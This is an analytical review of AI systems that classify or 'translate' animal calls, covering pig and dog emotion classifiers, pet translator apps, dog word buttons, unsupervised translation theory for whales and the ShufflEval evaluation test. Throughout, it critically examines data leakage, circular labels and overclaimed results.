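Briefer and colleagues trained an image-recognition network on spectrograms of pig calls, which are pictures of how a call's energy is spread over frequency and time. The network got the valence right for 91.5% of calls and picked the right situation out of 19 for 81.5%. However, the team split the calls at random, so one pig's calls could be in both the training and the test data, as in some of the infant-cry studies. Not every pig was recorded in both pleasant and unpleasant situations, so recognising a pig's voice could be enough to get the valence right.

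A second analysis in the same paper controlled for the individual pig. It combined four measurements of each call, including its length, weighted to best separate the groups. On calls held back from the fitting, it classified valence correctly 61.7% of the time, against 50.5% by chance, and the situation 19.5% of the time, against 14.3%. For high-pitched calls alone, the valence result was not detectably better than chance, but only 225 of those 1,901 calls came from pleasant situations, which made any difference hard to detect.

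A shortcut may explain only part of the drop from 91.5% to 61.7%, because the network had the entire spectrogram and the second analysis had only four numbers. Separating the two explanations would require testing the network on pigs left out of its training.

Lefèvre and colleagues kept all of each animal's calls in either the training set or the test set. Their classifier builds hundreds of decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. It got 89.49% of 904 test calls right, but 736 of those calls came from unpleasant situations, so a program that always answered "negative" would have scored 81%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on positive and negative calls, is a fairer measure. The classifier scored 83.9% on it, compared with 50% for a constant answer. Even that figure is probably a little high, because the researchers chose the split of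 animals that gave the best results.

A farmer would care more about calls from unpleasant situations that the classifier labeled positive. It labeled 179 of the test calls positive, and 53 of those came from unpleasant situations. On a similar mix of calls, a barn monitor with this error rate would be wrong about three times in ten when it reported that an animal was content.

Even when no animal appears in both the training and test data, a classifier can still use background noise to identify where a call was recorded, a problem that also affects studies of babies' cries. Briefer and colleagues noticed that their network had split the "reunion" calls, which came from experiments run by two teams, into separate clusters. They could not tell whether the teams' slightly different procedures had changed the calls or the network had picked up each team's background noise. Further checks suggested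 that noise probably did not drive the overall result, and the researchers had already selected the 7,414 calls for low noise from a database of more than 38,000. Since five teams contributed recordings, a stronger check would be to train the network on four teams' recordings and test it on the fifth's.

In the dog study, Abzaliev and colleagues' best model identified the right dog out of 74 in 49.95% of segments, compared with 5.03% for always naming the most common dog. They warn that this test does not rule out shortcuts. They recorded the dogs at home, so the echo in a dog's kitchen, for example, could help the model identify it.

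Arousal can also be mistaken for valence. Castration and slaughter are far more arousing than huddling, so a classifier that detected only a pig's arousal would get many of the valence labels right. *Age, empathy, familiarity, domestication and call features enhance human perception* (Greenall, Cornu and colleagues, 2022) reports strong evidence that different species express arousal in similar ways, but says it is unclear whether the same is true of valence. *Positive and negative contexts predict duration of pig vocalisations* (Friel, Kunc and colleagues, 2019) reports that clear indicators of valence in pigs are still rare.

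Briefer and colleagues concede that arousal may explain their results on how noisy a call sounds. They think call length is a safer indicator of valence, because pleasant calls were also shorter in studies that controlled for arousal. To address this problem, Lefèvre and colleagues used only contact calls, left out situations of extreme fear or distress, and balanced calm and excited situations within each valence. Their score is lower than the pig network's, but it is better evidence that the calls of hoofed mammals carry information about valence.

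### Four sounds a dog makes at a stranger

Abzaliev and colleagues began with Wav2Vec2, a network that had learned from 960 hours of human speech by predicting stretches of audio hidden from it, and then trained it further on dogs. For the context task they kept each dog's recordings together, testing on seven or eight dogs at a time. The model was right 62.18% of the time. The same network without the human speech scored 58.45%, and always giving the most common label scored 56.37%. (The most common label covers only 43% of the segments overall, so this baseline seems to have used the most common label in each test group, which makes it harder to beat.)

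Training on human speech helped, but that doesn't mean barking resembles talking. Abzaliev and colleagues compare the improvement to earlier findings that training a network on music helps it process text.

A stranger was present in all four contexts, and the labels partly describe the sound: "very aggressive barking at a stranger", "normal barking at a stranger", a negative squeal and a negative grunt. The model did very well on grunts, with an F1 score of 0.91 out of 1, and much worse on the two kinds of bark, at about 0.5 each. The researchers had also dropped a fifth context, barking when somebody attacks the owner, because in early experiments the model could not distinguish it from very aggressive barking at a stranger, though the two events are very different for the dog. These results support an output like "grunt" or "bark, possibly aggressive" much better than one about what the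 dog thinks is going on.

### Valence and arousal from a formula

Huang and Situ wanted to avoid relying only on fixed categories, because emotions blend into one another and a list can't distinguish mild anxiety from severe. Their network has eight labels but also outputs a score for valence, from −1 to 1, and one for arousal, from 0 to 1. The choice is still forced, since the network returns both scores for any three seconds of sound.

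No dog could supply numbers to train on, so Huang and Situ computed them. Arousal is the loudness of the clip on a logarithmic scale. For valence, they first rescale three properties of the sound to run from −1 to 1, then combine them as follows:

valence = 0.45 × brightness − 0.35 × loudness + 0.25 × zero-crossing rate + a fixed amount for the emotion label

Brightness is how far the sound's energy is weighted towards high frequencies, and the zero-crossing rate is how often the sound wave changes sign. The fixed amount depends on the clip's existing label, from −0.18 for "fearful" to +0.14 for "excited".

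Under this formula, the same bark scores as more aroused and less happy when the dog is closer to the microphone, and a loud door slam scores as high arousal. The assumption that brighter sounds are more pleasant is also doubtful. Lefèvre and colleagues found the opposite in hoofed mammals, whose positive calls had less energy at high frequencies, though dogs may differ.

The network's outputs correlated with the computed values at 0.90 for valence and 0.72 for arousal, where 1 is perfect agreement. These figures show that the network learned to approximate the formula, but they would be just as high if the formula had nothing to do with how dogs feel.

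Huang and Situ acknowledge the risk of circular reasoning and report two checks. In the first, two large language models rated 500 clips from written descriptions of each clip's brightness, loudness, zero-crossing rate and duration. Their ratings agreed fairly well with the formula, but the formula uses three of those four properties. In the second, a veterinary behaviourist listened to 200 clips, and 175 of the ratings fell within 0.2 of the computed values. The second check is better evidence, but it relies on one person's judgement of the same sounds and includes no measurement of the dogs. Huang and Situ leave it to future work to have several people rate each clip.

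The data also have problems. Of the 42,553 clips, 25,570 are copies of other clips with the speed or pitch altered. The paper describes a random split of the whole collection, so a bark can be in the training set while its altered copy is in the test set. Huskies make up 42.5% of the clips, and if most of the fearful clips came from one breed, a network could score well on "fearful" by recognising the breed. Testing the system across dogs of different sizes should help with this, but one half of that test lists 31,200 training clips from small and medium dogs, when the whole collection has only 13,729 such clips.

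The formula can also miss suffering. Huang and Situ note that a dog with separation anxiety may whimper quietly while highly aroused, and a loudness formula would score it as calm. They anticipate that an owner might neglect a dog because the AI labeled it fine. But they call the technology ready for immediate commercial use and name a product, the LingChongTong AI pet emotion translator. They also propose giving the two numbers, with the dog's size and sex, to a language model and prompting it for the pet's "inner voice".

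### Pet translators

MeowTalk, a phone app for cats, sorts meows into 11 "intents (states of mind)" with a model trained on sounds that veterinarians labelled. Its App Store listing advertises more than 280 million meows analysed, but this figure measures use rather than accuracy. The free version can assign only three basic intents to a cat, while the paid version can assign all 11, with "no blurred translations".

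When a GeekWire reporter first tried MeowTalk, the family cat was waiting for a treat and the app returned "mommy". Owners can add their own labels when they think they know what their cat is asking for, and the app uses these to train a model for that cat. Akvelon's *MeowTalk* page describes the method as transfer learning, which adapts a network already trained on other data so that it needs fewer examples. A separate model for each cat makes sense because people are bad at interpreting the meows of cats they don't know. But the owner's labels are guesses, as are the labels in infant-cry apps that learn from parents' reports.

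Scientific American's *What Is Your Cat Trying to Say?* reports that the Chinese technology company Baidu applied for a patent on a more ambitious system in December 2024. According to TRT World's *Baidu files patent to decode animal sounds using AI technology* (2025), the system would combine an animal's sounds with data on its behaviour and physiology, identify its emotional state, map that state to "semantic meanings" and put those into human language. Adding behaviour and physiology improves on using sound alone, but the later steps are harder to justify. If the system passes on only the emotional state, the final sentence can't contain more information about the animal than the name of that state. A system that recognises eight states, for example, can distinguish at most eight kinds of signal, so any further detail in its sentences has to come from somewhere else.

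### Word buttons for dogs

Soundboards for dogs need no classifier, but they force a choice in the same way, because every press produces one of the owner's words, whatever the dog wants. The dog can also press nothing, an option a softmax classifier lacks. McGill University's *The Dogs That Speak* describes Bunny, a sheepadoodle famous on social media, looking out of the window when the sun reappeared after wildfire smoke had hidden it. She walked to her buttons, pressed "is" and looked at her owner. A listener could easily take this as the start of a remark about the sun.

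Human hearing also involves a forced choice. *Let's talk about "talking" dogs!* (Lenkei, Pérez Fraga and colleagues, 2025) explains viral videos of dogs "saying" words by categorical perception, the brain's habit of assigning an in-between sound to the nearest category it knows, so that listeners hear a moan between two vowels as one of them. Oskar Pfungst, who had exposed Clever Hans, similarly concluded that the sounds of Don, a German "talking" dog, gave listeners the illusion of speech.

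*How do soundboard-trained dogs respond to human button presses?* (Bastos, Evenson and colleagues, 2024), from Federico Rossano's group, tested whether dogs understand the buttons, with precautions against cueing similar to Pfungst's. In 30 homes, one researcher covered the relevant buttons with coloured stickers, and a second pressed the colour named over headphones without knowing which word it stood for. Music drowned out the sound of the button, and the owner wore a sleep mask and headphones. The people who scored the videos could see the dog but not the humans. Another 29 owners ran a version of the test themselves, sometimes pressing the button and sometimes saying the word.

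A dog's odds of doing something play-related, such as picking up a toy, were about seven times higher after "play" than on average across the three words tested. The result for "outside" was similar. The evidence for "food" was inconclusive, possibly because the dogs had already eaten or did not expect a meal at that hour. Unconscious cues from the owner can't explain the results in the 30 homes, so at least some dogs had learned what tends to follow a button press.

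Dogs trained with word buttons may not have learned the recorded sound as a word. Higaki, Faragó and colleagues (2025), in *Sound quality impacts dogs' ability to recognize and respond to playback words*, point out that the buttons never changed places, so a dog could rely on position. They also found that a commercial button removes much of the sound of speech, especially below 1,000 and above 5,000 hertz. Seventeen dogs that obeyed three spoken commands almost perfectly did much worse when the commands came from a loudspeaker, and worst when they came from a button.

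This does not refute the comprehension study, because those 17 dogs had not learned the commands from a button. A dog with its own soundboard hears the distorted version every day and could learn it as a separate sound. Dogs in the owner-run tests responded about equally to spoken and pressed words. This suggests that position alone doesn't explain their behaviour, but they may have learned the spoken word and the button separately.

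Understanding a button when someone else presses it is also different from using it to say something. Bastos, Houghton and colleagues (2024), in *Soundboard-trained dogs produce non-accidental, non-random and non-imitative two-button combinations*, analysed 194,901 button presses that the owners of 152 dogs had logged over 21 months. Some pairs, including "food" with "play", occurred more often than expected from how often each button was pressed. Since every household laid out its board differently, dogs pressing buttons by accident would not produce the same favourite pairs. Most dogs' combinations were far from random, but a few dogs' were close to it.

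The team also found only a minimal link between how often owners pressed a button and how often their dogs did, and concluded that the dogs were not simply copying. The coefficient was 0.014 in a model of counts. If that is the effect of a single owner press, fifty extra presses would be associated with about twice as many presses by the dog, so copying may matter more than "minimal" suggests. Owners also decided what to log, and the researchers accept that some may have opened the app mainly when a press looked interesting.

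Non-random pressing fits several accounts of what a press means to the dog. A dog may want to go out, or may have learned that one button makes people get up and pay attention. The paper leaves the question of reference open, but the university's press release, UC San Diego's *Dogs Use Two-Word Button Combos to Communicate, Study Shows*, quotes Rossano as saying that dogs press buttons "to express their desires and needs". Some of the pairs also don't look much like English. "Want" with "now", which a person might expect from an impatient dog, occurred less often than chance would predict. Both papers list the buttons' manufacturer among their authors' affiliations, as Lenkei and colleagues also mention.

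To test whether a dog's button presses carry meaning, researchers would create a situation in which the dog wants one particular thing, move the buttons around, and record which one it presses. Sofia, a professionally trained dog, has reliably pressed keys to request things such as a walk or a game. Rossano's group says owner-trained dogs still need controlled tests of this kind.

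## Animal translation: text generated without a known correct answer

A system that writes free text can return anything from "food call" to "I missed you", while a classifier with eight emotion labels can return only one of the eight. Scoring a free-text translation would normally require comparing it with one known to be correct, and nobody has one for whales or dolphins. Researchers who hope to translate these animals' calls therefore start from methods that learn without example translations.

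### Learning from two separate piles of text

Translation software usually learns from paired texts, such as parliamentary debates published in both English and French. But programs can also learn from separate collections of text in each language, with few or no pairs. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a puzzle. The Welsh sentences are "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". The English sentences are "sharks eat sharks", "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring" and "herring eat mysidacea" (small shrimp-like animals).

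"Bwytaodd" occurs in every Welsh sentence and "eat" in every English one, so they probably match. Only one sentence in each language repeats a word, so the repeated words, "siarc" and "shark", should match too. "Eog" appears with "siarc" and "salmon" appears with "sharks", so "eog" should be "salmon", which leaves "bennog" for "herring". This solution, reached without a dictionary, is roughly right.

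Real systems do something similar with whole vocabularies. They represent each word as a point in a space with many dimensions, so that words people use in similar ways lie close together. Then they search for a simple transformation, such as a rotation, that lays one language's points over the other's.

This works for English and French because people write about much the same things in both. Whales don't talk about smartphones, and English has few words for what an animal with sonar perceives. Goldwasser and colleagues call this difference in subject matter the domain gap. They also expect animal communication to share little, if any, structure with human language, so a whale's calls may have nothing that corresponds to a verb.

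Data are scarce as well. *OpenWhistle* (Mustun, Semenzin and colleagues, 2026) released the largest public collection of dolphin sounds, with about 180,000 whistles from five dolphins at a reef in Eilat, Israel. The collection is 114 hours long, while the network that researchers adapted to dog barks was first trained on 960 hours of human speech. Experts labelled 8,354 of the clearer whistles, and 91.3% of those were name-like signature whistles, so the labelled data offer little material for learning what other whistles might mean.

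### Ruling out translators that produce nonsense

Goldwasser and colleagues, all four affiliated with the whale research organisation Project CETI, asked whether translation could succeed anyway. To define a correct translation, they imagined a mermaid fluent in English and sperm whale. They defined a translator's error as the share of whale messages it translates differently from the mermaid.

They then dropped the requirement that English text resemble what whales talk about. Their weaker assumption is a broad prior, which gives every English text a probability based on how plausible it is as a translation. A language model could supply this prior. GPT-3, for example, gave "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father".

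The learning procedure applies each translator in a family of candidates to all the recorded messages and keeps the one whose English outputs are jointly the most probable. A wrong translator should eventually produce something like "I died 3 times tomorrow", and every such sentence lowers the joint probability of its outputs.

How well this works depends on how much the animals have to say. In the first of two simplified models, a language consists of facts linking pairs of things, such as "sharks eat salmon". English has *n* things, the whales talk about *r* of them, and each thing takes part in *d* facts on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how far the two sets of facts agree. After *m* whale messages, with at least 99% probability, the chosen translator's error is at most a constant times

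log *n* / (α²*d*) + (1/α) × √(*r* log *n* / *m*)

More recordings shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. The first becomes small only if the language is rich or the common ground is large, and if α is halved, *d* must be four times as large to keep the term the same. For 1,000 things and α = 0.5, the first term is about 28/*d*. For α = 0.1 it is about 690/*d*, so even ignoring the unknown constant, each thing would need known links to most of the others to bring the term below 1. The formula gives an upper limit, so the real error could be lower.

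The second model assumes no structure at all. Whale messages and plausible English merely exclude some of the same nonsense, a share α of all possible texts. The error is then at most on the order of

ln(number of candidate translators) / (α × the smaller of *m* and |*T*|)

where |*T*| is the number of different messages the animals have. Once researchers have recorded the whole repertoire, further recordings don't help. The candidate translators must also follow a rule much simpler than a phrase book with a separate entry for each message. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower limit, so within this model the requirement is a real one.

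Sperm whales communicate with codas, short rhythmic sequences of clicks. Maier (2026) reports in *Listening to the Deep* that roughly 22 types have been catalogued and that the two most common make up about two-thirds of recordings. If each coda were a whole message, the repertoire would be far too small to narrow the possible translators to one. Under the theory, there is hope of translation only if whales build many different messages by combining codas or by varying them in ways that the catalogue misses.

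Goldwasser and colleagues tested the theory on artificial languages. In one experiment, the source language covered nine things and the target language ten, which allows 3,628,800 possible translators. Richer languages were easier to translate. They describe the work as only a first step and conclude that translating animals may be feasible if their communication is complex enough.

The theorems also assume that a correct translation exists and that the right translator is among the candidates. Nobody has shown either for whales, and the procedure would not reveal if either assumption were false. It always returns the translator with the most plausible output, and would do so even if the recordings were of a creaking hinge.

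### What happens when the signal says little

Bayes' rule shows where the words in a translation come from:

P(text | signal) ∝ P(signal | text) × P(text)

The left side is the probability of a text once the signal is known. The first factor on the right is how likely an animal would be to make this sound if it meant that text. The second is the language-model prior, the probability a language model gives to the text before taking any signal into account. (The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".)

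Suppose a system has three candidate translations for a dolphin's whistle. The probabilities below are made up.

| Candidate text | Prior | After a whistle that fits all three equally | After a whistle ten times likelier under the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I missed you" | 90% | 90% | 83% |
| "Is anyone there?" | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| "(something about echolocation)" | 1% | 1% | 9% |

If a whistle fits every candidate equally well, it leaves the prior unchanged, and the system outputs "I missed you" whatever the dolphin did. A whistle that favours the third text by ten to one still doesn't change the output, because that would take evidence of more than ninety to one.

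Language models learn from text that people wrote, including many stories in which animals talk about love and loneliness. A model translating dolphin signals is therefore biased toward human emotions and away from anything a dolphin might communicate that people rarely write about. This bias can produce a hallucinated translation, which is fluent text that the input signal does not support. Such a translation can sound better than a correct one because the model's prior gives higher probability to text that reads naturally.

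Goldwasser and colleagues show how strongly coherence affects these probabilities. They gave GPT-3 two whale messages that they had invented without using whale data. The openings were about equally likely, but one mentioned a reef and the other an ocean basin. Both continued with the same sentence about sea turtles at the reef. GPT-3 assigned the first message about 10,000 times the probability of the second.

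A strong prior is useful when the signal is informative. Speech recognition relies on one to choose between phrases that sound alike, and so do communication aids for people who can't speak. A whale translator can't combine a prior with the signal in this way, because nobody knows what sounds a whale makes when it means a given sentence.

Deng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Conditioned Animal Vocalization Generation*, built a model that generates animal calls from text. They collected 31,191 calls of 42 types from six species, including hyenas, goats and zebra finches. For each type, they summarised the scientific literature on the associated behaviour, and GPT-5.6 turned the summary into 500 descriptions. Its instructions prohibited unsupported inferences, but no person checked the descriptions. A separate classifier recognised the intended type in 62% of the generated calls,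 compared with 89% of real ones. When the text given to the call generator named only the species, the figure was 23%.

The descriptions clearly affect the sound. But all recordings of the same type share one pool of descriptions, so a translator built by reversing the model could not distinguish the meanings of two bleats of the same type. Any further detail in its output would come from GPT-5.6. Deng and colleagues say that their results do not show direct understanding of behaviour.

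The formula also makes Zengiaro's objection, that translation forces human categories onto animal signals, more precise. Goldwasser and colleagues partly accept this objection, since "(something about echolocation)" is their own example of what the mermaid might have to write. They add that people blind from birth can understand verbs about seeing as well as sighted people do, so a gap in experience need not prevent understanding. But blind people learn those verbs by talking with others, and no whale has talked with a human. People also rarely write vague placeholders, so the prior gives such a placeholder a low probability even when it is the right answer. Telling the language model that the speakers are whales, as Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, would help with the topic, but the model would still rely on what people have written about whales.

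### Calls that sound alike

Goldwasser and colleagues also assume that the source is already text. To turn recordings into text, someone must first decide which sounds count as the same symbol.

In *Towards Leveraging Sequential Structure in Animal Vocalizations*, Sarkar and Magimai.-Doss (2025) converted marmoset and dog calls into strings of symbols. They cut each call into short slices, assigned each slice one of 50 symbols, and compared the strings by counting the edits needed to turn one into another. On one set of marmoset calls, they used the strings to identify the right call type out of 12 with 55% balanced accuracy, compared with 8% expected by chance. A simple classifier that used the original measurements, averaged over each call, reached 74%. For identifying the right dog out of 80, the classifier scored 59% and the string method 17%. Part of the gap may come from the cruder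 method of comparison, but converting calls to symbols evidently can lose a lot of information before translation begins.

Sounds that a computer groups together may not belong together for the animal. *From Cacophony to Communication* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Yossi Yovel of Tel Aviv University, argues that units of communication are meaningful only in terms of how the receiver perceives them. Yovel's team tested this on toddlers who could not yet talk fully, because adults partly know what toddlers' sounds mean. The children were in distress, calling a parent or asking for food.

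Xinhua's *AI can recognize animal sound patterns but may miss their meaning* (2026) reports that two neural networks grouped the recordings better than traditional sound analysis did, but still put different messages together and separated identical ones. One network had learned from animal sounds and the other from adult speech. According to Hayadan's *״היי עטלף, מה אמרת הרגע?״* (2026), they also missed the rise in urgency over a series of calls. The study shows that such grouping can fail for a species whose messages people already partly understand, though its sample was too small to show that it always fails.

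Research on zebra finches offers a way to test interpretations of calls without a known correct answer. Julie Elie of the University of California, Berkeley, has helped identify about 11 types of call, for situations such as hunger, danger and conflict. *AI could help humans "talk" to birds* (Greenwood, 2026) describes experiments in which the birds more often confused calls with similar meanings than calls that merely sounded alike. These mistakes are evidence of how the birds group the calls, which recordings alone can't provide. Elie's sound-based algorithm could not always separate distress calls from aggressive ones, according to Scientific American. The finch results support an output such as "distress call", but they took more than a decade of work on a small bird that researchers can watch in a laboratory.

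### What the main projects have produced

None of the best-known systems outputs a sentence on an animal's behalf.

| System | Output | Level of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Project CETI's coda studies | Coda types, rhythms and frequency patterns | A call occurred; context, in a study of ships |
| WhAM, from Project CETI | Synthetic codas | None, because the output is only sound |
| NatureLM-audio, from Earth Species Project | Species, call type, life stage, descriptions of sounds | A call occurred and what kind of animal made it; some call types also imply a context |
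| DolphinGemma, from Google | Dolphin-like sounds | None, because the output is only sound |

Project CETI's best evidence concerns the structure of codas. Its researchers found that codas vary in rhythm, tempo and finer timing, and that certain combinations recur. They called this system a phonetic alphabet, although an ordinary alphabet spells words and nobody has identified any words in codas. RSPCA's *Are we ready for AI communication with animals?* (2025) refers to a "143-click phonetic alphabet", but 143 is the number of recurring combinations, not clicks. The RSPCA does add that the meaning is still to be decoded.

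The project's researchers have also compared frequency patterns within codas to vowels. National Geographic's *When ships are nearby, sperm whales change their calls* (2026) goes further and says that some codas "function like our vowels". In English, changing a vowel can change a word's meaning, as when "bat" becomes "bit". To show that codas work this way, researchers would have to change only the frequency pattern and find that listening whales respond differently. They would also have to rule out more ordinary explanations for the pattern, such as the whale's angle to the microphone or a side effect of how it makes the click.

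Yogev Israeli (2026), in *לא רק אותות בודדים*, reports a study of thousands of click sequences (codas) from Caribbean whales, which found that a whale's signals reflect up to ten earlier signals from another whale. Conversation and improvised music both have this property, so it does not show that the whales are conversing.

Generative models have so far produced hypotheses. Maier describes how Beguš, Leban and Gero trained a network to produce realistic whale codas, then set its internal variables to extreme values to see what changed in the sound. If one variable reliably controls the number of clicks, for instance, that number may matter to whales, or it may only help the network imitate them. WhAM, which the project presented in 2025, generates codas from an audio prompt and could supply sounds for playback experiments.

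In July 2026 the project published a study of whales near ships. *Sperm Whales Seem to Change Their Calls When Ships Are Near* (Bassi, 2026) reports that several whales shortened the intervals between clicks and used one coda pattern more than another when vessels were around. *Sperm whales change how they communicate when ships are nearby* (Baisas, 2026) had the summary line "They may be talking about you." People also speak differently in loud places, usually without discussing the noise. The measurements support the claim that the whales' calls vary with context, but they don't show that the calls are about the ships or the people on them.

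Earth Species Project's NatureLM-audio takes a recording and a question typed in English. The online demonstration of a newer version, *NatureLM-Audio 2*, finds individual calls in a clip of up to 30 seconds and labels each with a species and a call type, with confidence scores. An experienced field biologist could check these results.

The training text deserves more caution. Earth Species Project's *Broadening Audio-Language Capabilities for Bioacoustics* (2026) announced a dataset of 44 million pairs of audio and text, made from 6.5 million clips. Language models wrote some of the text by turning field notes into questions and answers and by describing calls from pictures of their sound. The team filtered the results for unsupported statements. Training a version of NatureLM-audio on the new data raised its accuracy from 28.7% to 97.9% on multiple-choice questions about descriptions of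 calls. Asking the same questions without the audio can show whether a model is answering from the wording.

Earth Species Project's *What if a Model Knows More Than it Can Say?* (2026) reports that this model's performance could vary with how people phrased a question. The paper concludes that the model had learned more about animal sounds than it could reliably express, and describes making it more flexible by merging it with the language model it was built from. That conclusion may be right for identifying species, where researchers can check the answers. For a question about what an animal feels, nobody could tell whether a new phrasing had drawn out hidden knowledge or changed the guess.

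DolphinGemma is a language model for dolphin sounds. It converts recordings into symbols and predicts which are likely to come next, much as a text model predicts the next word. It can continue a whistle sequence without representing what the whistles mean to a dolphin. Popular accounts claim more. Komando (2026) is titled *Scientists built an AI that can nearly talk to dolphins*. Repetition alone doesn't make a sound a word, since coughs also recur, but azaiagenda's *dr dolittle ai* says the recurring patterns the model finds "basically amount to dolphin 'words.'"

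### The dispute over "decoding"

Several field researchers object to the goal of talking to animals as well as the headlines about it. Stephanie King, who co-leads a long-running dolphin study at Shark Bay in Australia, thinks asking whether humans might "speak dolphin" does the animals a disservice. Talk of cracking or decoding animal language pushes scientists towards premature claims, she argues in *Can AI really help us 'talk' to animals?*. She wants researchers to study dolphin communication on its own terms. She isn't against AI, but she makes her students match photographs of dolphin fins by eye because it teaches them details of behaviour. The elephant researcher Joyce Poole called talking to animals "kind of gimmicky" and said that understanding them is enough.

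The projects' own statements partly support Luke Rendell's complaint that some organisations treat decoding as a matter of "when". Goldwasser and colleagues wrote that translation may be feasible *if* the communication is complex enough, but Project CETI tells visitors to its public site, *Listen to the whales*, that "Each click is a conversation".

Earth Species Project's *Meet the Researchers Building the Foundations of Animal Language Processing* (2026) describes the work as building general tools for biologists and says the team also studies what the models learn. Wild Animal Initiative's *AI is learning to talk to wild animals* (2025) suggests that direct communication might one day replace the indirect measures of behaviour and physiology that welfare scientists now use. César Rodríguez-Garavito of New York University, whose programme has published an ethical framework for these technologies,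 thinks AI could bring animals' perspectives into law and policy, including rules on marine protection.

The critics are right about the present evidence, since no project has shown that it can translate even one animal message into a sentence. But many of the hoped-for benefits don't require such translation. For example, evidence that ships change how whales call could inform a shipping rule even if no one knows what the calls mean. Wild Animal Initiative's hope is harder to defend, because researchers would need those same indirect measures to check whether a translated report of a feeling was correct.

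Rodríguez-Garavito also warns that people could use AI to lure or manipulate animals for entertainment or exploitation. This may become possible before translation does, because a generated call can make an animal approach even if the person playing it doesn't know why it works.

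## Testing a translation that cannot be compared with a correct one

A generated call may bring an animal to a loudspeaker, but that doesn't show what the call means. The philosopher W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) describes a similar problem with human language. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and writes down "rabbit" as the translation. But "undetached rabbit part" fits just as well, because anyone who sees or points at a rabbit also sees or points at its parts.

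In everyday cases of this problem, two meanings fit everything observed so far, and a later observation separates them. If a linguist has heard "gavagai" only when a rabbit was running, the word could mean "running animal" until a dog runs past and nobody says "gavagai". Quine's thesis is stronger. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, "it can never be settled" which object a speaker is referring to. *Quine’s indeterminacies* (2013) quotes his view that whether two expressions mean the same has no answer beyond what people's dispositions to speak can settle. Choosing "rabbit" is a sensible working rule, but the evidence doesn't exclude other translations.

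No experiment can refute Quine's thesis, but animal researchers don't need to refute it, since confusing a rabbit with its parts would do little harm. A much bigger problem for them is that several ordinary translations can fit the same observations. If a bird gives a certain call whenever a hawk appears, the call could mean "hawk", "something big overhead", "hide" or "I'm frightened". Flying a paper kite over the birds would help to separate the first two meanings but not the last two, and only "I'm frightened" reports a feeling. Without a translation known to be correct, researchers can examine the English text alone, look for observations that separate rival meanings, or measure how the animals respond.

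### Shuffling the turns

*On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes a test called ShufflEval that needs only the translator's output. The paper illustrates the problem of judging a translation without a correct one by presenting a passage in Santali, a language spoken mainly in India, with three English "translations". One is about a religion, one about a railway line, and one about children and wild animals. A reader who doesn't know Santali can't tell which is faithful.

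ShufflEval works as follows.

1. Divide the recording into turns, according to which animal is calling.
2. Have the translator put each turn into English separately, without access to the others.
3. Rearrange the English turns at random.
4. Show a language model the original and the shuffled order, and have it choose the one that reads more naturally.
5. Repeat with other shuffles and count how often the original order wins.

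If a translator invents its text, it might turn the first call into a remark about fish and the second into one about the weather. No order of these turns will read better than another, so the original order will be judged better than a shuffled one about half the time. The test only works if the turns are translated separately, because a model given the whole exchange could invent a coherent conversation.

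For a translation *T* with *k* turns, the loss is

loss(*T*) = 1/(*k*! − 1) × Σ ρ(*T*, shuffled *T*)

The sum runs over every order except the original. ρ is 1 if the judge picks the shuffled version and 0 if it picks the original, so the loss is the share of shuffles picked over the original. The score is one minus the loss. Six turns can be shuffled in 719 ways, so Paradise and colleagues drew ten at random. They showed the judge each pair twice, swapping the positions the second time, because some models tend to pick whichever text comes first.

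The team tested the method on human languages, for which reference translations exist. They used ten Wikipedia articles in each of ten languages with little written material online, with the English versions as references. Fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, translated the first six paragraphs of each article. GPT-5 then judged the order of the translated paragraphs. In an earlier check, it had picked the original order of ordinary English paragraphs 96% of the time. GPT-4 separately scored each translation against the English article. The team then repeated the experiment with 13 of the models on ten languages that GPT-5 had constructed to be unlike human ones.

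The shuffle score and the reference score had a correlation of 0.54 for single articles. Averaging each translator's scores raised the correlation to 0.96 on the Wikipedia languages and 0.78 on the constructed ones. Averaging by language gave 0.86 on the Wikipedia languages and 0.94 on the constructed ones.

Averaging removes noise, some of which arises because Wikipedia articles in different languages aren't exact translations of each other. The method therefore seems better at ranking translators than at judging a single translation, but someone reading one whale exchange would want the single translation judged. The translators also ranged from a weak model to a very strong one, so almost any measure of general ability would have put them in roughly the right order. For the constructed languages, the prompt included a description of the language and its culture, but nobody can supply such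 a description for sperm whales.

A low score doesn't prove that a translation is wrong. Paradise and colleagues imagine cows whose calls mean "I'm here. Where are you?", over and over. These turns make as much sense in any order, so even a perfect translator would score 0.5. A high score can mislead too. If every turn began with a rising number, a translator that got only the numbers right could score perfectly. Paradise and colleagues reply that anyone reading the output would notice.

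### Would invented feelings pass?

Suppose the correct translation of a whale exchange is "I'm diving", "Wait for me", "How long?", "Ten breaths". A second translator produces "I'm diving, my darling", "Wait for me, I hate being alone", "How long? I'm worried", "Ten breaths, and I'll miss you". The judge compares this second version with a shuffled copy of itself, so the invented feelings appear in both. The judge still picks the original order, because the question comes before its answer. The embellished translation should therefore score about as well as the accurate one.

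Invented feelings could even raise the score. If whale clicks get louder during an exchange, a translator could turn quiet clicks into "I'm uneasy", louder ones into "I'm frightened" and the loudest into "I'm terrified". The turns would then read best in their original order, even though the translator had detected only loudness. The noise of an approaching boat could have the same effect. Readers would notice if a translation consisted only of numbers, but they might well believe one that described a whale's fear.

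A translator that consistently replaced one meaning with another would also pass. It could turn "I'm hungry" followed by "There's food over here" into "I'm lonely" followed by "There's company over here", and the order would still make sense. A score well above 0.5 is evidence that the translation kept some information about sequence. That rules out pure invention but doesn't support any particular word, especially not a word for an emotion. ShufflEval is still an easy way to discard bad translators, especially alongside a check of what they output when given noise.

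Paradise and colleagues also argue that experiments on animals may not be worth their cost while translation is still poor. They compare a team that runs *n* experiments with a team that only collects recordings. Suppose a recording costs a fraction ε of what an experiment costs, and the recording team spends 1/*c* of the other team's budget. With at least 99% probability, its loss is then higher by at most

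√(ε*c* × (3*b*/2 + 10/*n*))

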